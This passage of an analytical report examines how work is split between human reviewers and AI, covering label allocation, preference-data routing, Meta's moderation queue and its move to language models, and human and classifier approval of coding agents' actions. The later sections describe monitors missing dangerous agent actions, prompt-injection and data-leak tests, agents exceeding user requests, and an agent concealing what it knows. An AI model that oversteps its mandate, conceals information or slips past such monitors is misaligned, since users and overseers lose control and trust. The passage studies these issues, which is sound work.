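The new policy had a gap of 2–6%, compared with 10–12% for an even split and 128% for a greedy policy. The pilot study mostly did worse than an even split because about six labels per question are too few to estimate a variance reliably.

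The gain over an even split is modest: with 1,000 labels, the confidence-bound policy needs about 6% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The gaps are calculated from the formula *A*/*n* using each question's true residual variance, so they measure how well a policy divides the labels but leave out the error from estimating λ with few labels. At the smallest budget, each question has only about seven labels.

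Adaptive allocation helps only if the AI's reliability varies between tasks. When Ye and colleagues rescaled the data so that all questions had the same residual variance, the even split was ideal and the adaptive policy had a gap of 1.9%. When they doubled the spread of these variances on a logarithmic scale, the even split's gap rose to 40% and the adaptive policy's to 12%. In simulations, a better AI reduced the variance under every policy by the same proportion and did not change which policy was best. An organisation therefore needs to know how much its AI's reliability differs between tasks, and average reliability is of little use for this. Ye and colleagues suggest using the adaptive method only when there are at least about ten tasks and ten labels per task.

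### Why labels on hard items bias an average

The Neyman rule assigns more labels to difficult tasks, but within each task people label items drawn at random. Items chosen for their difficulty would not represent the rest of the task.

Suppose two chatbots both give good answers 90% of the time when the AI judge is confident and 60% of the time when it is unsure. The judge is unsure about 10% of the first chatbot's answers and 30% of the second's, so their overall rates of good answers are 87% and 81%. If people label only the answers the judge is unsure about, both chatbots score 60%. Labelling more of those answers would only make the organisation more confident in the wrong conclusion that the chatbots are equally good.

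The same problem affects prediction-powered inference. If people label mainly the items on which the AI errs most, the average correction is too large for the other items. The remedy is again inverse-probability weighting, here of the differences between human and AI labels.

### Choosing the best system with a biased judge

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this remedy to choosing between versions of a service, such as different chatbots or rules for routing support tickets. An AI judge scores each case cheaply, and people can audit some of the scores at a higher cost. The aim is to find the best version with a set level of confidence at the lowest total cost.

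An automated judge's scores alone can't guarantee the right choice. Suppose the judge gives chatbot A an average of 0.80 and chatbot B an average of 0.75. A is better if the judge overrates both equally, but B is better if it overrates only A by 0.10 because A writes longer answers. The scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which chatbot is better. In a simulation where the bias differed between versions, a policy without audits never chose the best version.

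Their method, PP-LUCB, repeats these steps:

1. Pick the version with the highest estimated quality and, among the others, the one with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Have the judge score a new case for each of the two.
3. Request a human audit of each score with a probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar cases, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. Update each version's estimate, which is its average judge score plus the weighted average of the audited errors.
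5. Stop when the leader's lower confidence bound is above every other version's upper bound.

The third step uses the Neyman rule within a single version. If the judge's errors average zero on two kinds of case, with a variance of 0.25 on the first and 0.05 on the second, people should audit the first kind about 2.2 times as often. The confidence bounds hold at all times, so the organisation can check them after each case without raising the risk of a wrong choice.

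In simulations with four versions of quality 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge score. The average total cost was 1,552 when auditing at a constant rate and 809 with targeted auditing, with similar accuracy. However, both totals are too low for the published stopping rule. A budget of 1,552 pays for at most 776 scores for each of the two leading versions, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.08 for each version from the judge scores alone. That is too much to separate 0.7 from 0.6. The simulations must have used tighter bounds or another stopping rule, so they are better evidence for how to place audits than for what a guaranteed choice would cost.

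Ao and colleagues report that, on a task of classifying real support tickets, the method picked the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by 90%. They also extended the method to handle late audits by widening the confidence bounds to allow for audits still pending. If every audit arrives within a fixed time, the decision is delayed by at most that time. Their live test of delays was easy because one model was always right and the other was right about 7% of the time.

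Organisations may also have several AI judges with different prices and strengths. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose a set of judges for each item and request human labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty.

### Routing preference labels for training

Developers train language models partly on preference labels, which record the better of two answers. They can use these labels to train the language model directly or to train a reward model, which scores answers. Human labels used for training need not be representative. Concentrating them on hard comparisons may produce a better model, although the same labels would give a misleading estimate of its accuracy.

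In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Lester James Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and AI labels. They used the predictions to decide which comparisons to route to people.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the largest savings since then. Its method looks for comparisons the AI has probably labelled wrongly.

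1. A general-purpose language model labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores both answers in each comparison.
3. The method ranks the comparisons by how strongly the scores support the AI's label. It reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly and sends the next most doubtful ones to people.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the AI labels that look reliable. The process then starts again from the ranking.

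On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained models' answers to those of the same model before preference training.

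| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human, targeted | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right comparisons for humans to label was not enough. When Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few thousand corrections have little effect if the training set contains many more AI labels with the same mistakes.

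The accuracy figures probably overstate what ordinary human labels would achieve. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators agreed only 63% of the time on the original helpfulness data behind HH-RLHF. If two people agree that rarely, even a perfect model can match one person's labels only about 76% of the time. An accuracy of 90% therefore suggests that the reference labels were much more consistent than the original ones.

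*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that requests human labels where the expected improvement is largest. It also gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts poorly and to any group the developer wants to prioritise. A small model labelled comparisons on behalf of many different people, and three stronger models estimated where those labels were wrong.

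With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the new method recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought. Choosing comparisons by the small model's own uncertainty recovered 40–49%. In absolute terms, the new method beat the best alternative by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point measure of prediction quality. The people and their preferences were also synthetic. The priorities strongly affected who received accurate labels but had little effect on the trained model, whose results for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings.

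Human labels can also guide AI labelling without making up most of the training set. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 26 million preference pairs this way. They tested each reward model on human-labelled pairs, looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong, and had language models label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In a test of one round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Including human-labelled examples in the language models' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI filtering without them.

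The gain from human annotation depended on the quality of the work. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the data subsets used. Annotators with detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants improved it by 3.2 points.

### When human labels are not worth their price

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. For each synthetic example, AI wrote the conversation and both answers, then chose the better answer. The researchers trained three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used another language model to judge the results.

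At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got slightly worse. Human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and was still behind on summarisation at that budget. Training on one human source, based on votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse.

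Mixing human and synthetic data did not help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. In almost every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B won 52–56% of comparisons with reference summaries when trained on mixtures, compared with 59% when trained on human data alone and 72% on synthetic data alone.

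These mixtures included human examples without regard to where the AI was weak, so they do not contradict the results for targeted labels. Human labels chosen at random also added little in Xu and colleagues' test. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping. The type of label may matter as well. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how to split a budget between asking people for the right answer and asking them which of two AI outputs is better.

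## How has adaptive review worked at Meta?

By 2022, Meta was using a learning policy to choose which posts its human reviewers saw, and had tested it against its predecessor on live posts. Since 2025, Meta has moved much of its human review to language models, and it has published much less about how it now divides the work between reviewers and models.

### From fixed quotas to a bandit

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki et al., 2022) describes a platform where about 15,000 people reviewed over 2 million posts a day in late 2021, or roughly 130 each. Risk models flagged the posts. Some were classifiers trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others were simple rules that matched particular phrases. Meta removed the clearest violations automatically. Reviewers had time for only some of the other flagged posts, and any they didn't review stayed up. Meta therefore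 aimed to send reviewers the posts where their time would prevent the most harm, rather than compare an AI verdict with a human one.

Meta had tried two other methods first. Originally, each type of violation, such as nudity or hate speech, had its own risk score and a fixed share of reviewers, so the system could not adapt as violations changed. Meta then switched to a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), that ranked posts across all types. WPIE did better overall but was less precise on particular violations than the specialised models. Meta retrained it only periodically, and it explored too little to pick up new kinds of violation quickly.

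The third system was a contextual bandit. It kept all the specialised models and learned from reviewers' verdicts how much weight each one deserved.

### One post through the system

After the 2021 final of the European football championship, racist comments about black players spread as emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing risk models would have taken too long, so Meta wrote a new rule that flagged posts combining those emojis with talk of football. The example below follows one such post, with invented numbers.

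1. Every risk model scores the post.
2. The system converts each score into an expected severity, because a score of 0.6 from one model may mean more than 0.8 from another. It splits each model's scores into ranges and learns a multiplier for each range from posts that people have reviewed. Severity is a number that Meta assigns to each type of violation, and it is zero for a harmless post.
3. The system adds an uncertainty bonus to each multiplier, equal to *σ*√(log(1/*δ*)/Σ*x*²). Here *σ* is the typical size of the prediction error, the sum runs over the scores *x* of the reviewed posts in that range, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the true multiplier is higher still.
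4. The post takes the highest severity that any model gives it.

Suppose reviewers have seen only four posts flagged by the emoji rule, all with a score of 0.8. Two were violations with a severity of 6 and two were harmless. The average severity and the typical error are both 3. If *δ* is 5%, the bonus adds 2.6 to the severity.

| Risk model | Score | Expected severity | Uncertainty bonus | Total |
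|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Bullying | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| New emoji rule | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.6 |

The next step brings in the audience. Meta's measure of what a review achieves, which it calls integrity value, is

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity.

The constant keeps severe posts with few viewers from being overlooked. The queue ranks posts by how fast this value is changing, because a post that is spreading quickly does more harm for each hour it waits. If the emoji post is gaining 2,000 views an hour, its score is 2,000 × 5.6 = 11,200. It goes ahead of a post with a well-established severity of 8 that is gaining 1,000 views an hour, which scores about 8,000. Without the bonus, the emoji post would score only 6,000 and go second. It would also go second after 400 reviews with the same mixture of results, because the bonus would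 have fallen to about 0.26.

When a reviewer becomes free, the system shows them the top post, and their verdict sets its true severity. The system updates its multipliers every five minutes, so the verdict soon affects every other post that the emoji rule has flagged. Verdicts lose weight each hour, and the system ignores them after a certain age, so the bonus for a neglected risk model normally grows again.

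The published formulas have two gaps. If the first few posts that a new rule flags are all harmless, the estimated error is zero, and the bonus disappears unless Meta sets a starting value that prevents this. If a rule is right half the time, its first four flagged posts will all be harmless about 6% of the time. The bonus also multiplies the score, so a post that every risk model scores at zero gets no bonus. The bandit can learn quickly whether a new rule is useful, but only after someone notices the new violation and writes the rule.

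The ranking also doesn't account for how a verdict would help the system assess later posts. Lykouris and Weng found the same short-sightedness in optimistic rules for shared queues.

### The August 2021 test

Meta chose the bandit's settings with a simulator that replayed the previous 30 days. Upper confidence bounds did better than Thompson sampling in the simulator. Meta then ran a live A/B test from 9 to 20 August 2021 in markets that included North America, Australia, and speakers of Indonesian, German, Hindi and Japanese. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs chosen by WPIE and 963,908 chosen by the bandit.

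The bandit raised integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%) with the same reviewer capacity. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match it.

Both methods ran over the same days, so a change in the news or the season cannot easily explain the difference. The bandit was probably better, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The interval is surprisingly wide for over two million jobs, probably because a few severe posts with huge audiences make up much of the total value.

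Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets midway through the test because of world events. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, and Dari and Pashto are Afghanistan's main languages. Excluding these markets kept the crisis from distorting the average, but it also means the test gives little idea of how the bandit performs when what people post changes suddenly, which is the situation an adaptive policy is meant for.

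The result also depends on the metric, integrity value. Meta sets the severity weights, and different weights could give a larger or smaller gain. The metric leaves out violations that never reached a reviewer and subtracts nothing for harmless posts that reviewers removed by mistake.

The estimate of 780,000 hours probably covers only part of Meta's review work. At 2,000 hours a year, it equals 390 full-time reviewers, or 2.6% of 15,000. But 13% more value should take over 13% more time, because additional reviewers would work on lower-ranked posts, where each review achieves less.

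### The move to language models

In November 2024, Meta still described a queue ranked by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. Posts that depended on context went to people with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how, by May 2025, language models were taking posts out of the human queue when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. In terms of the two-threshold rule, the AI had taken over the items below the lower cut-off. Meta had also audited its older automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and raised the confidence needed for a removal. People made these changes by hand after looking at the results, and Meta estimates that such steps halved enforcement mistakes in the United States within a few months.

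In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years, each once it consistently outperformed current methods, and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta says that in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. It also says that they work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

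In the announcement, Meta assigns the AI repetitive review of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. The second assignment reverses Meta's position in 2024, when it listed novel content among the things that people tend to judge better than technology. The change may be justified, since Meta says the new systems adapt to new slang and code words. But accuracy figures go out of date fastest in these areas, so these areas need the most frequent human checks.

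By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta and would handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same story, dates the halfway point to 2025. The 50% is a share of the work that used to go to people, who never saw most posts. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a blog post from a civil-society network, omits the target's limit to certain types of content and refers to 90% of Meta's content moderation.

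Meanwhile, Meta and its contractors were cutting staff. In April, the Irish news site The Journal reported that the contractor Covalen had told workers in Dublin that 720 roles were at risk. Over 500 were in AI annotation, and others were in moderation and quality analysis. Covalen declined to comment on the number, according to RTÉ's *Fears for hundreds of jobs at outsourcing firm Covalen*. Meta was also planning to cut about 8,000 of its own jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and APC says the cuts reached the teams responsible for platform integrity.

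Meta's language models train on past decisions by human reviewers. If job cuts mean that people decide fewer cases and annotators label fewer examples, Meta has less new evidence for correcting or checking the models. The cuts are not evidence that moderation got worse.

### The dispute over quality

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. They said the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts that should stay up (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

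Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, and the AI is weak in languages that account for a tenth of posts. The table uses the costs from the running example, 10 for an error and 2 for a review.

| Posts | Share of posts | Human error rate | AI error rate | Cost if a person decides | Cost if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's strong languages | 90% | 10% | 6% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
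| AI's weak languages | 10% | 10% | 33% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.7% | 3.0 | 0.87 |

Here the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, but more than three times as many in its weak languages, where human review would still be worth paying for. We therefore can't use the overall average to judge whether a complaint about particular languages is justified.

Meta also did not give the information needed to interpret its two percentages. A fall of 13% could mean from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%, and Meta did not break the result down by language or type of violation. The Decoder reported the same 13% and 10% in June, as results of tests since March, so the figures do not show whether quality changed as the AI took on more work. In the same period, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and test results for one model may not hold for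 the other.

The employees' accounts are a different kind of evidence, because staff who handle complaints and escalations can find failures that don't show up in an average, and they know which teams no longer exist. But they mostly see the cases that went wrong, so they cannot say how common such cases are, and they may judge a new system harshly if colleagues have lost their jobs to it. According to heise online, insiders in the June reporting also made the more specific complaint that Meta had too few metrics for measuring how well the AI performed. Meta rejects this.

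Meta publishes some measurements of precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* explains that people estimate it by labelling samples of removed content, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). At the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are evidence against a general collapse in the accuracy of removals, at least up to June. However, they combine decisions by people and AI worldwide, and a system can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations.

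A second metric, prevalence, captures what the platform misses by measuring the share of all content views that are of violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models for the drop. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

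Meta was also changing how it measured prevalence at the same time. In early 2025, Meta's *Prevalence* described samples labelled by people. A year later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports on. Measurement changes can have large effects. In late 2025, the nudity figure for Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. That change is about as large as the improvement that Meta credits to language models on Facebook. If similar models now moderate posts and help measure the results, they may miss the same violations in both roles.

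### Who or what decides the split

Public sources do not show whether a learning algorithm or a series of management decisions determines how much review goes to AI in 2026, or whether the bandit from 2022 still ranks posts for human reviewers.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a sequence in which each system must meet accuracy benchmarks and beat current methods in tests that compare its decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers. The enforcement area then moves to "AI-first enforcement", with continuous monitoring afterwards. The process is adaptive in a broad sense because results determine the next step, but either managers reading test reports or a program could run it.

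The reported target for the end of the year suggests that managers set the AI's share of the work. Under a learning policy, that share would depend on the AI's measured accuracy, so nobody could fix it months ahead. There was also company-wide pressure to automate. Reuters found that Meta had explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI agents, but had dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, as The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* recounts. That plan was not specifically about moderation. Informants cited by heise online say the savings are meant to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies. Even if managers set the overall share, an algorithm could still pick the individual posts.

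The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has asked for more evidence. In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs call for regular audits based on actual performance, and for published test results that show how the models do in different cultures and conflict zones. To judge the reallocation itself, outsiders would need more detailed data:

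- the share of posts that the AI decides in each language and policy area over time, with the date of each change, the model in use and the reason for it. This would show whether the share followed measured accuracy or the budget.
- error rates for the AI and for people on the same randomly drawn posts, including posts left up, as judged by experts who do not know where each verdict came from
- each post's probability of human review, so that analysts can correct for uneven checking
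- results from a random share of posts that stay with the old process, which would repeat the live comparison of 2021.

Collecting the error rates would take little of Meta's review capacity. If people are wrong on 10% of the posts in some language and the AI on 13%, the gap would be twice its standard error in a sample of about 900 posts judged by both. Covering 100 languages would take 90,000 posts, less than a twentieth of what Meta's reviewers handled every day in 2021.

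## How does the approval of AI agents' actions shift as experience builds?

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carry out a task as a series of actions, such as reading and editing files, running commands and sending network requests. The user largely decides whether to review each action personally, leave it to an automated approver or skip review. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model checks actions instead, and another mode skips nearly all checks. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

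A user who approves actions more freely after good results follows an informal adaptive policy that, like a greedy policy, includes no planned exploration. Feedback is less selective than in content moderation because users often notice a deleted file or a broken program even if they didn't review the action that caused it, though they may not notice a leaked password.

Good results are also weaker evidence than they seem when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a review costs 2, as in the running example, but a harmful action costs 1,000. A review that always catches harm is then worthwhile if more than 0.2% of actions are harmful. After 100 harmless actions in a row, a user can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.2% takes about 1,500 harmless actions in a row.

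### What Anthropic measured

The largest data set on this shift comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and compares users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% among more experienced users.

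Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but less reassuring explanations also fit the data. Someone who reached 750 sessions in the five months after sign-up averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. New users begin with manual approval by default, so part of this shift may be people changing a setting they never liked. Users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer refuse them, so interrupting becomes their main way to stop an action. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users aren't paying more attention.

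Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not count how many harmful actions ran or how many interruptions prevented one, so it cannot show whether experienced users are safer.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions from Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude also made these classifications and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares of actions involving people are probably lower.

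### How closely people read the prompts

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work.

Many users admit to skimming permission prompts, although a high acceptance rate alone is not a sign of carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners and asked 107 of them about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read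 prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away.

Reading an approval prompt carefully does not help much if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

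### Automated approvers and their error rates

Claude Code's auto mode allows actions that only read data and most edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo later. A classifier checks riskier actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it.

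OpenAI's equivalent starts from a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex can work without asking for approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent replaces the person only for actions outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 of which Codex took within the sandbox. Manual approval would have meant an interruption for each of the other 720. The reviewer agent approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

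The table gives the developers' own error rates from March and April 2026. Prompt injection means hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
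| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions | | 0.4% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | | 0.9% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of missed danger but also the least precise. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, asking the agent to clean up a code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

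These figures also depend on human verdicts. Trębacz and colleagues measured blocked requests against ones that users had approved, so if users approve reflexively, some of the 0.9% may have been correct refusals. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. Fewer new cases will be found if employees stop reading prompts. This is another example of selective feedback, and it limits what the developer can learn about its own classifier.

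### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August, Anthropic reported a direct comparison between human testers and a classifier. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

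These testers would also have added little as a second check on the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so their errors were not independent of the classifier's.

Developers working on their own projects may well be more careful than these testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, real users would have to be several times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier on commands like these.

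Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

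### What still goes to a person

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it said that auto mode could be a step backwards for users who check every action carefully. OpenAI also stops a task after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer agent does not guarantee security and cannot see what happens inside the sandbox.

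Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate when sending more actions to people is worthwhile. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would flag about 850 harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the dangerous ones, or 0.7 on average. Adding the second stage cuts the false alarms to about 40 but raises the misses to 1.7. If infallible people replaced the second stage, they would stop one more dangerous action but have to review about 860 actions. If each review costs 2, this is worthwhile only if a dangerous action costs more than about 1,650. If people caught only 14% of the dangerous actions sent to them, as the testers did, nearly nine of the ten would run. People would probably look harder at actions they knew a filter had flagged, but whether human review was useful would depend on how much harder they looked.

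### A game of asking and overseeing

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses when an AI agent should involve a person. The person knows how much each outcome matters, and the AI knows whether its proposed action is sound. In each round, the AI either acts without asking (play) or asks. At the same time, the person decides whether to allow the action (trust) or step in (oversee), but can stop it only if the AI asks. Both receive the same payoff, which is reduced by asking and by overseeing.

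Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors can detect whether the shelf is sound, but the operator knows only that the chance of a hazard is 30%. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot proceed.

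What happens next depends on how she interprets a question from the robot. If she ignores the fact that it asked, she steps in only when the chance of a hazard is above

*q*\* = (430 + *c*ₒ)/(430 + 840),

where *c*ₒ is the cost of overseeing. With no such cost, *q*\* is about 34%. At 30% she would trust the robot even if it asked, so asking achieves nothing. The robot stays silent, and the stack falls.

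If both understand that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard, a question is enough to make her stop it. The robot is unsure whether she is someone who would want a hazardous retrieval stopped, and gives this a probability *b*. Asking is worthwhile if *b* is above

*b*\* = *c*ₐ/(840 − *c*ₒ),

where *c*ₐ is the cost of asking. With a cost of 100, the threshold is about 12%. If *b* is 50%, the shared rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval over never asking. The 30% chance of a hazard affects the size of the gain but not the decision to ask, because the question itself tells her that the hazard is real.

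Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents. Her estimate must rise by 0.18 in log-odds to move from 30% past 34%. If each hazardous action raised it by 0.01 on average, at least 18 such actions would have to run first. Alternatively, the robot can start asking before she takes its questions seriously, even though she will ignore the first one. Tong proves that this beats never asking if *b* exceeds *b*\*/*γ*, where *γ* is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. With *γ* = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 13%. It remains an open question whether asking early also beats waiting for her to learn from accidents.

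The thresholds assume two types of person and two levels of quality, independent beliefs about them, and a person who can only accept or stop the action. They also assume that the AI knows when its action is harmful and shares the person's interests. An agent that doesn't realize its action is harmful would not ask, and one that conceals what it knows would break the shared rule. An outside classifier can help in both cases because it does not rely on the agent to flag the action.

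Under the model, near-universal approval could arise even without tiredness. If an agent asks before almost every command, the user can't tell from being asked whether a command is dangerous, so a user who believes that commands are good on average will approve them all. Users may reject so many more plans than commands because they know better than the agent what the task is for.

### Justified trust or fatigue?

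As users gain experience, they check fewer actions and accept nearly all the prompts they still see. This pattern could come from justified trust or from approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. A simple example using the reported 93% and 97%, which assumes that users never refuse a good action, shows that approval rates can't distinguish between the two.

| Situation | Actions that deserve refusal | Share of these the user refuses | Approval rate |
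|---|---|---|---|
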